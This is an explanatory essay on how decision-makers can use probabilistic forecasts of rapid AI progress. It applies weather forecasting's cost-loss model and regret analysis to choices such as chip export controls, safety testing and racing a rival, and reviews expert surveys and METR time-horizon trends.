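# Relying on a forecast of rapid AI progress in high-stakes decisions

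## What the forecast says and what a decision takes from it

AI forecasters estimate when computer systems will reach a given level of ability and how quickly the world will change around that point. Companies build data centres, governments restrict trade and funders choose projects based partly on these estimates, and many of these decisions are hard to reverse. Some are worthwhile only if AI progress is rapid, and others only if it is not. *Rapid progress* here means that AI takes over most AI research, or most of the work people do at a computer, within about five years.

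The same policy can turn out well or badly depending on when powerful AI arrives, which policymakers don't know. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of American export controls. In 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. If AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies arrives in 2028, China will have had little time to build its own chip industry, the United States will have more computing power when it matters most, and the controls will look wise. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had thirteen years, and a strong reason, to learn to make the chips itself, and may have pulled ahead. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger while the controls were being drafted, but officials had shorter timelines in mind.

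### A milestone, a date and what comes after

A forecast of this kind estimates when AI will reach a *milestone*, meaning a defined capability. A good definition describes something an outsider could in principle check. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small and frequently quoted forecasting group, defines one milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

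The choice of milestone can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The survey's date for a 50% chance of the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later.

Some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, but some of it is real, because a capability can exist in a laboratory long before anyone organises work around it. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when the first system has a capability, when the capability spreads into widely used products, and when it affects productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across manufacturing.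 AI may well take less time, since software reaches users over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million within two months), but the stages still come at different times. A computer scientist who forecasts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 can both be right.

The label "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hides most of these differences. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that the best existing systems already qualify. He would set the bar a bit higher, but concedes that this is now debatable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several other events that people try to date under the heading of AI timelines, including when AI research goes on without people and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Anyone preparing safeguards has to finish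 before the point of no return, while an investor cares more about when customers start paying.

Forecasters also differ in what they assume about human interference. The AI Futures Project's notes had long implied that its forecast dates allowed for interference such as government intervention, but its forecasters had thought little about it, and some had assumed there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the dates conditional on work going as fast as is technically feasible. A legislator weighing a law to slow AI down should not mistake such a date for a prediction of what will happen under the law.

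Decisions also depend on how fast AI advances after the milestone. Two people might both name 2030 for the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, the AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that can do all parts of AI research better than the best people. One expects such a system to improve its successors so quickly that AI overtakes experts in every other field within months, while the other expects years of waiting for chips, experiments and factories. They would give a government quite different advice. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says this period is at least as important to forecast as the date but gets far less attention. The forecasters themselves are very unsure how fast change will be. When Brendan Halstead, one of the group, adjusted its model in August 2026, he limited the gap between automated coding and AI that matches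 top experts to two, five or ten years, or set no limit, with an equal chance of each.

### Reading a timeline

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. It should give a probability for each year, with some left for the distant future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, publishes his full probability distribution, and Ord used the early 2026 version as an example of how to read one. The milestone in that forecast is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

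The curve peaks in 2028, the *most likely year*, or mode. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. His *median*, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was 2030. His *80% interval* ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, leaving a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later.

The peak comes before the median because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late. Probability is therefore concentrated in the next few years, with a long tail over the following decades. Ord's own timeline, for a somewhat different milestone, has a similar but more spread-out shape, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

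Ord also sorted Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term, which makes them easier to use:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | |

If the forecast is shortened to "2030", or "in four years", Ord thinks almost everyone would hear something like three to five years. But the chance of arrival during the presidential term that contains 2030 is only 35%, so a planner who prepares for that term alone has prepared for the wrong one nearly two times in three. The single year also leaves out the 10% chance of arrival within about twelve months, when only existing preparations would be of any use, and the 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker who understands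 the curve and concludes that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. That conclusion understates the information in the curve a little, but it is a better summary than "four years".

Most decisions depend on the probability that the milestone arrives before a date specific to the decision, rather than on the median. For example, if a trade restriction gives a lead over a rival that lasts until January 2029, the chance that the milestone arrives during the lead is 28% on Kokotajlo's numbers. If the lead lasts until January 2033, the chance is 63% on the same forecast.

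Quoting a single year also makes it harder to tell whether a forecaster has changed his mind. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI could transform the world around that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date (for example, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian). The AI Futures Project objected that several of these reports had compared an old most likely year with a new median. In the distribution above, the most likely year and the median are two years apart, so a reader who confused them would see a two-year delay even if the forecast had not changed. Kokotajlo did move his median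 later, but the reports exaggerated the size of the change.

Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in November that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. They put the chance of AI that matches top experts arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The premises behind such forecasts remain "hotly contested", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The new figures should be read the same way as the old ones, since even the top of that range leaves a 35% chance that AI matching top experts does not arrive before 2028.

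### Three uses of a forecast

People who cite the same forecast may rely on it to very different degrees. The least demanding use is as a reason to prepare. Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning, where officials plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter greatly and whether a response would need work in advance. For this purpose a forecast only has to show that advanced AI could plausibly arrive early, and a probability curve as wide as Kokotajlo's easily does that. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should not carry on as if it won't erupt merely because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. Sarma and colleagues warn that, if pushed far enough, this reasoning will justify almost any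 amount of precaution, since someone can always point to a small chance of catastrophe.

A forecast is often one input among several. A government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same probabilities and still choose differently, because they want different things, have different options and can bear different losses. The probability matters too, and a rise from 10% to 40% ought to change how much someone spends or how soon. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance.

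A decision relies most heavily on a forecast when it would make no sense without it. Sarma and colleagues argue that strict near-term safety requirements assume advanced AI will arrive early, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes it will arrive late. A decision to wait can therefore depend on a forecast as much as a decision to act. A simple test is to suppose that the milestone is certainly twenty years away and see how much of the case for the decision remains. The case for a government team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would be nearly unchanged, because today's systems need testing too. There would be no case left for a data centre whose cost only fully automated research could repay. For chip controls, the answer depends on their purpose. Keeping advanced chips out of a rival's weapons would still be a reason for them, but securing a lead in a few decisive years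 would not.

Problems arise when people accept a forecast as a reason to prepare for a possibility, then use it to justify betting heavily on that possibility. The fact that nobody can rule out AGI in 2028 is a good reason to write a plan for it but a poor reason to stake a national industry on it. Even careful forecasters can base a plan on one number. In a February 2024 remark collected by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo expected to need "the money" within three years because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%, although the same estimate implied an even chance that he would need it later.

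### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can act on rapid progress that does not come, or fail to act on rapid progress that does.

Acting on a forecast of rapid progress that does not come has drawbacks beyond the money spent. The chip controls may lead China to learn to make the chips itself. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs, which big companies bear more easily than start-ups, and the research that a premature rule discourages, which nobody can count afterwards. Ord adds that if the years pass without the upheaval that people warned of, the public may dismiss their other warnings too.

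If decision-makers fail to act on progress that does come, dangerous capabilities could be in use without safeguards, and regulators could be improvising in a crisis. Recent experience suggests that people are prone to underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, by a little. These underestimates are a reason not to treat slow progress as the safe assumption, though they don't show that the larger milestone is close.

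Sarma and colleagues observe that failing to prepare causes vivid harm that people can trace to its cause, while the harm from preparing too much is scattered and slow. That seems right for safety rules, but the opposite is probably true for a company that builds ahead of demand. Its shareholders can see an empty data centre, but the business that a more cautious rival missed appears in nobody's accounts. So the error that a decision-maker fears more may simply be the one that other people would notice.

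Mowshowitz, who in November 2026 put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% but not far below, considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it has no fallback in case none arrives that year. Neither outcome would prove the forecast wrong. An event with a 27% chance fails to happen nearly three times in four, and someone who prepared for it may still have chosen well if the burden of preparing was small enough compared with the loss it would have prevented.

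## How sure a decision needs to be

Weather forecasters have an exact rule for when the burden of preparing is small enough to justify preparing. Their *cost-loss model* describes someone who must decide whether to protect against bad weather before knowing if it will come. Protection costs C whether or not the weather turns bad. Without protection, bad weather causes a loss L. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström.

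Let p be the probability of bad weather. Someone who protects pays C for certain. Someone who does not protect loses L with probability p, which averages p × L over many such occasions. Protecting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, that is, when p is greater than C/L, the *break-even probability*. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a regional governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a hurricane. If evacuating costs a tenth of the losses the storm would cause in an unprepared city, the governor should order it once the chance of the storm passes 10%.

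At that threshold, the governor is right to order evacuations even though nine in ten turn out to be needless. Many everyday decisions have similarly low thresholds. Richardson reports studies that put the ratio at 3% for raisin growers drying their fruit, between 1% and 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Because the threshold depends on the costs, no single standard of proof suits every decision. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) criticize the 5% significance level that scientists commonly use for this reason, since it stays the same however serious a mistake would be.

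The model also shows what people lose when a forecaster gives them only a yes or no. Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast for rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no forecast didn't help users whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6, because it was too cautious for some and too bold for others. The probability forecast helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. A forecast that AGI will arrive "in 2030" has the same defect, because it gives no probabilities for people with different thresholds to use.

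### When the action may not work

When the rule is applied to AI, rapid progress takes the place of bad weather, and L is the loss it brings if nobody has acted. Few actions would prevent all of that loss, so q stands for the chance that the action works. If rapid progress happens, the action saves q × L on average, so the break-even probability becomes C/(qL). Richardson gets the same result by dividing the cost by the part of the loss that protection can prevent.

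Suppose two actions each have an even chance of preventing the same loss of, say, $100 billion. The first costs $2 billion and might be a government team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and keeps an emergency plan ready. Its break-even probability is 2/(0.5 × 100), or 4%. The second costs $30 billion and might be a long halt to the construction of data centres. Its break-even probability is 30/(0.5 × 100), or 60%.

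The same forecast can therefore justify the first action and not the second. Suppose the loss comes when AI matches top human experts. In early 2026, Kokotajlo put the probability of this happening by January 2029 at 28%, which is seven times what the first action needs but less than half of what the second needs. The AI Futures Project's November range of 35% to 65% is entirely above the first threshold, but only the top end is above the second, so anyone proposing the second action needs a much better forecast than this range.

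*Regret* is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the world that actually comes about. The figures below average over the cases where the action works and those where it fails.

| Choice | Regret if progress is rapid | Regret if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Take the action that costs 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Do without it | 48 | 0 |
| Take the action that costs 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Do without it | 20 | 0 |

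The 48 is the 50 that the first action would have saved, minus its cost of 2. The break-even probability is the regret of acting needlessly divided by the sum of that regret and the regret of failing to act, so 2/(2 + 48) gives 4% and 30/(30 + 20) gives 60%. Nobody can avoid the risk of regret entirely. In a paper on natural hazards, *A Bernoulli Formulation of the Land-Use Portfolio Model*, Champion (2008) calls preparing for an event that never comes only "narrowly incorrect", because people have to choose before the event, often with imperfect knowledge.

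Dividing regrets also works when a policy's cost differs between the two worlds. A law that limits how fast companies may develop AI costs little if they were not going to move fast anyway, but in a world of rapid progress it holds back something valuable, and the cost could include lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If such a law costs 30 when progress is rapid but only 2 when it is slow, with L and q as before, its break-even probability is 2/(2 + 20), about 9%, instead of 60%. If the costs are reversed, as for an investment that sits idle in a slow world and nearly pays for itself in a fast one, the break-even probability is 30/(30 + 48), about 38%. Two people who agree that a policy "costs 30" may therefore still disagree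 widely about how likely rapid progress must be to justify it.

An action that is worth taking even if progress is slow has a break-even probability of zero. Sarma and colleagues make this case for early preparation, arguing that technical staff and the means to evaluate AI systems would be useful in the meantime even if transformative AI did not arrive until 2050.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, extend the basic model to include the chance that people act on a warning. If false alarms make people less likely to respond to the next warning, it can be right to hold back a warning until the probability is higher than C/L. This is relevant to anyone thinking of announcing that AGI is two years away.

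### When the action can cause the loss

The examples so far assume that rapid progress is certain to cause the loss unless the action prevents it. In practice, the loss might not happen even without the action, and the action might itself cause a loss. Now let q be the chance, given rapid progress, that the action prevents a loss that would otherwise happen, and let h be the chance that it causes one that would otherwise not happen. Acting lowers the chance of the loss by q − h, so the break-even probability is C/((q − h)L). Defined this way, q can be no higher than the chance that rapid progress would cause the loss without the action, so if that chance is one in ten, even a perfect remedy has a q of only 0.1.

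For the action that costs 2 and has a q of 0.5, an h of 0.3 raises the threshold from 4% to 10%. An h of 0.45 raises it to 40%, and an h of 0.48 raises it to 100%, so the action would only break even if rapid progress were certain. Once h is as large as q, the action does at least as much harm as good and still costs money, so no probability of rapid progress can justify it.

Racing a rival to build superintelligence may be an action of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for the United States in a race with China. China might win anyway, which lowers q. The other two raise h. The race could start a war, for instance if a state that feared for its nuclear deterrent became quick to strike in a crisis. It could also lead developers to neglect safety and people to lose control of the AI they build.

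Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true and rivals know it, they have reason to attack the project before it is finished, and losing control of something so powerful would threaten the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman also think the advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other states could keep up. Very fast growth is also when control is hardest to keep. On this argument, the assumptions that make winning valuable also raise h.

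The size of h is still a guess. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races and none for a state that pauses. It supports the 15% with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they do not establish a particular figure. In the paper's model, two rivals both do better by pausing if they think losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning. If they think it would be less bad than that, each races, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level.

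The size of h also depends on what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. If a rival will race regardless, much of the danger already exists, and joining the race adds less to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a range of cases, called the "suicide region", in which a developer releases AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because letting the rival win would be worse. A leader who compares racing with a world where nobody races will get a different answer from one who compares it with a world where only the rival races. Choosing the right comparison requires judging what the rival would do and whether an agreement could change it.

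Slowing AI down could also do harm. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, describes a common objection that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and leave the most important decisions to developers elsewhere who might be less careful or have worse values. The essay still argues that people have dismissed slowing down too quickly.

Many disputes that seem to be about timelines are therefore about q and h. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will arrive in three years can consistently favour racing, pausing or neither, so a better forecast of the date would not settle the matter. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues instead that the remaining disagreement over AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because many people who are not very worried expect AGI very soon but expect later stages to take very long. The post is partly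 right. How fast AI improves after AGI affects how dangerous a race would be and how much time any safeguard has to work, so a disagreement about h often includes a disagreement about speed. But that disagreement is about the years after AGI, and a median date for AGI does not resolve it.

### Several things have to go right

An action helps only if rapid progress comes, the action is finished in time and it then works, so these chances multiply. Suppose an action with a 50% chance of working has a 60% chance of being ready in time. Its q is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. For the action that costs 2, the break-even probability rises from 4% to about 7%, which hardly matters. For the action that costs 30, it rises from 60% to 100%, so even if rapid progress were certain, that action would do no better than break even.

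Each chance has to be estimated assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The relevant chance of finishing in time is therefore the chance *if progress is rapid*, which is lower than the chance of finishing on schedule in general. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready soon enough to be useful. Institutions also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, notes that American regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because of a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse want work to start now on some measures, such as agreements to share power after AGI, because they think these are feasible only before AI starts to speed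 up research.

A chain can be much longer than this. Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic checks at home as successive barriers between a state and victory in a race. If a state had an 80% chance of getting past each one, it would get past all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). But anyone can make a plan look hopeless by adding more steps. A fair estimate uses the chance of each step given that the previous ones have gone well, and adds the chances of any other route to success.

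The probability of rapid progress has to cover only the period when the action would work. For an action that works only from January 2029 to January 2033, that probability is 35% on Kokotajlo's forecast, below the 60% threshold for the costly action. The chance that the milestone arrives by January 2033 is 63%, which would narrowly clear the threshold, but 28 of those 63 points come from arrival before January 2029, when the action isn't ready. Multiplying the 35% by the chance of finishing in time would count the delay twice.

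Rapid AI progress would destroy the payoff of some projects. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact on the world, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book's expected value is therefore about 80% of what it would be if the author ignored AI. If the book was much better than the author's next best project before this reduction, it still is.

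### Losses with no price and no second chance

The rule requires a number for L, but some losses have no market price. Palmer and Richardson accept that the governor's loss includes human suffering, but say that it must still have a numerical value in principle. Richardson suggests a way to avoid naming that value, which is to have the decision-maker imagine paying for protection and say how likely the disaster would have to be for the protection to be worth buying. The answer is the break-even probability, which already reflects the value the decision-maker places on the loss.

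The calculation also works backwards, from a decision to the loss it assumes. Someone who gives up 2 for an action with an even chance of working, on a 1% chance of rapid progress, is treating the loss as at least 400. This can show that people who thought they disagreed about forecasts actually disagree about something else, such as the size of the loss. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to grant only a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and one commenter replied that the chance is far below 1% even within a decade. At 1%, the case for an action depends almost entirely on the size of the loss and on whether the action works.

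*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the share of national income worth spending to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that American agencies use when they set safety rules, which is roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If the risk of extinction is 1%, and 1% more spending cuts that risk by 0.01%, the best amount to spend is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of national income. In the full model, which makes more generous assumptions about what spending can achieve, the best share is 15.8%, and it falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be nothing.

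Jones places no value on future generations, so people who do would spend more. The weak point is the figure for how well spending works, which Jones chose because it seemed plausible. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces the risk from AI, so this figure is much less well established than the value of a life.

The cost-loss model is less suited to a loss that nobody can recover from, because it minimises the average loss over many decisions, and AI will take over AI research only once. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) examines how the best warning policy changes if the aim is to avoid very large total losses. In an example with thirty days, a hazard that strikes one day in thirty and a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, warning on 8% of the days when nothing happened gave the lowest average loss, while warning on 23% of them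 gave the best protection against very large losses. Richardson likewise shows that a cautious person should act at a lower probability than C/L.

Both results assume that protection works. If it may fail, the worst outcome is to pay for protection and still suffer the loss, which gives a cautious person a reason to hold back. Acting can also cause irreversible harm. A company that borrows heavily to prepare for rapid progress may go bankrupt if progress is slow, so caution is a reason for it to set a higher threshold. The rule also compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out what might be gained by waiting.

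### The objection from enormous stakes

If the loss is large enough, C/((q − h)L) is close to zero and almost any probability seems to justify almost any action. Philosophers call the extreme version *Pascal's mugging*. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for money and promises to return far more. When Pascal doubts the promise, the mugger instead offers so many happy days of life that even a minute chance of getting them outweighs the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) applied the problem to AI. An AI that calculated such prospects exactly would base its actions on tiny differences between tiny probabilities, whereas a person would dismiss the prospects.

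People make the same charge about AI policy, including Sarma and colleagues, who warn about limitless precaution. A Lawfare article on predictions of superintelligence within a few years applies the charge to racing, warning that leaders who think the contest is existential could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. It cites the Vietnam War and American support for coups in Latin America as results of similar fears during the Cold War.

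One reply to the objection that this is Pascal's mugging is that the probabilities here are not tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on Pascal's mugging says that the label applies only when the stakes are very high and the probabilities very small, and that people misapply it to anything with high stakes. It compares work on existential risk to voting, which also has a small chance of making a difference and which few people regard as a trick. A one in five chance of transformative AI within five years is far higher than the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The reply is weaker for a single person or a small grant, because what matters there is the chance that the particular action prevents the disaster, which may be one in a million even if rapid progress is likely.

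No neat rule exists for decisions where the chance of a huge gain or loss is tiny. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that a theory of how to weigh such chances will tend to be either reckless, giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something vast enough, or timid, passing up enormous gains to avoid a tiny extra risk. Both have consequences that are hard to accept. But when forecasters put the chance of rapid progress in the tens of per cent, a government can decide whether to pay for safety testing without solving this paradox, just as people buy house insurance without solving it.

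The cost of acting, C, can also rise with the stakes. Money spent guarding against one catastrophe can't be spent on others, such as pandemics or nuclear war. If those could also cause enormous losses, C is larger than the amount spent.

Most importantly, the size of the loss, L, multiplies h, the chance that the action causes the loss, as well as q, the chance that it prevents it. Suppose the loss is 10,000, the action costs 30, and the action has a 2% chance of preventing the loss if the forecast is right. If the action cannot backfire, it breaks even when the forecast has a 15% probability of being right. If it also has a 1% chance of causing the loss, the threshold rises to 30%. At 2%, no forecast can justify the action, and at 3%, acting on a correct forecast adds 100 to the average loss, before counting the cost of 30. As the loss grows, the cost matters less and the difference between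 q and h matters more, and few people can estimate that difference to within a percentage point. A leader who says that losing the race would be the end of the country, and therefore spares no expense, has left out the chance that the action itself causes that loss.

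## Putting a probability on rapid progress

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 30% of the past days given that chance. Nobody can check a forecast of rapid AI progress this way, because such progress will happen at most once. Forecasters instead ask experts, extend trends, or measure how much AI already speeds up the work of an AI company. These methods estimate dates for different milestones, so anyone combining the estimates has to convert them to a common milestone first.

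### Asking experts

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 survey that produced the dates of 2047 and 2116 for two similar-sounding milestones. The answers also depended on whether a question asked for the probability that a milestone would arrive by a stated year or for the year by which it would reach a stated probability. Someone with a settled view would answer both forms consistently, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, reports that they produced very different answers. The project takes this as a sign that most experts had not thought much about forecasting AGI. The survey also predates AI agents that can finish long programming tasks on their own.

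The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Each month the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, puts new questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 wave. It defines AGI as a system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

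The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting 2050 alone omits the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

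Those dates are late partly because the definition is so demanding. AI that did all of a company's research would not count if it was too expensive to sell or still did worse than good lawyers. The same experts expect AI to matter a great deal before then. LEAP also asked them how AI's impact by 2040 would rank against earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, since one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that many panelists expect enormous change without AI meeting every condition in the AGI definition.

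### The 23% that nobody had asked for

An earlier LEAP report described three futures for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid one. The blogger titotal, following up a complaint by another user, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous five years.

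The two questions can have very different answers. In an example adapted from titotal, a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. This panelist should expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). Conversely, a panelist who has the same opinion of the panel but expects 23% of it to choose "rapid" must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. The expected share and the probability are sure to match only if the panelist expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

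The best answer also depends on how LEAP scores it. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards giving the average. Under absolute error, the panelist's best answer in the example would be 20%, the share expected in the likelier future.

Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had answered the simpler question by mistake. The 23% therefore mixes answers to at least two questions in unknown proportions. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less than that had no scenario to choose, and this high starting point may have raised their other answers.

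The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking about the panel's votes instead of progress itself, because forecasts of the votes can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but thinks LEAP should also ask the direct question, which seems right. The 2026 question about AGI also asks about the panel's agreement, although a majority vote on a detailed definition is probably less confusing.

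### Extending a trend

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs a quantity with years of measurements and a level of it that counts as the milestone. Revenue is the simplest candidate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold annually. Reaching $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, would take 5,000-fold growth, or about six years at that rate, which gives a date of the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight but notes that every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off.

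An older method is to estimate how much computing power it would take to match a human brain, or to train one, and then work out when AI developers will have that much. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used a version of this method to reach a median of 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson's model assumed, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

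Most recent forecasts start from the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, devised the measure because AI models kept reaching the top scores on ordinary tests, so those tests couldn't show a long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined several sets of tasks and put them on one scale by how long they take people. The tasks range from 66 single steps that take a software developer between one and thirty seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

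METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year. On 8 May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which completed tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. The table extends the trend from there.

| Task length that counts as the milestone | Arrival if the horizon doubles every seven months | Arrival if it grows tenfold a year |
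|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Autumn 2029 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2031 | Early 2029 |

For the bottom-left entry, going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 hours takes 9.3 doublings, which is 65 months at seven months each. The dates differ by almost four years, although everyone using the table would accept the same measurement. Nobody knows which row to use, because it hasn't been shown what length of task an AI must manage before a company can do without its researchers. It is also unclear which column to use. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up so much of the computing budget that it can't expand as quickly. It still gives a median of about three years to AGI.

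Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that people were reading METR's study as a prediction of AGI within five years, though the study barely addressed AGI. Part of the problem is that completing a test task is different from doing a job. METR's *Notes* report that, on a different coding benchmark, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests.

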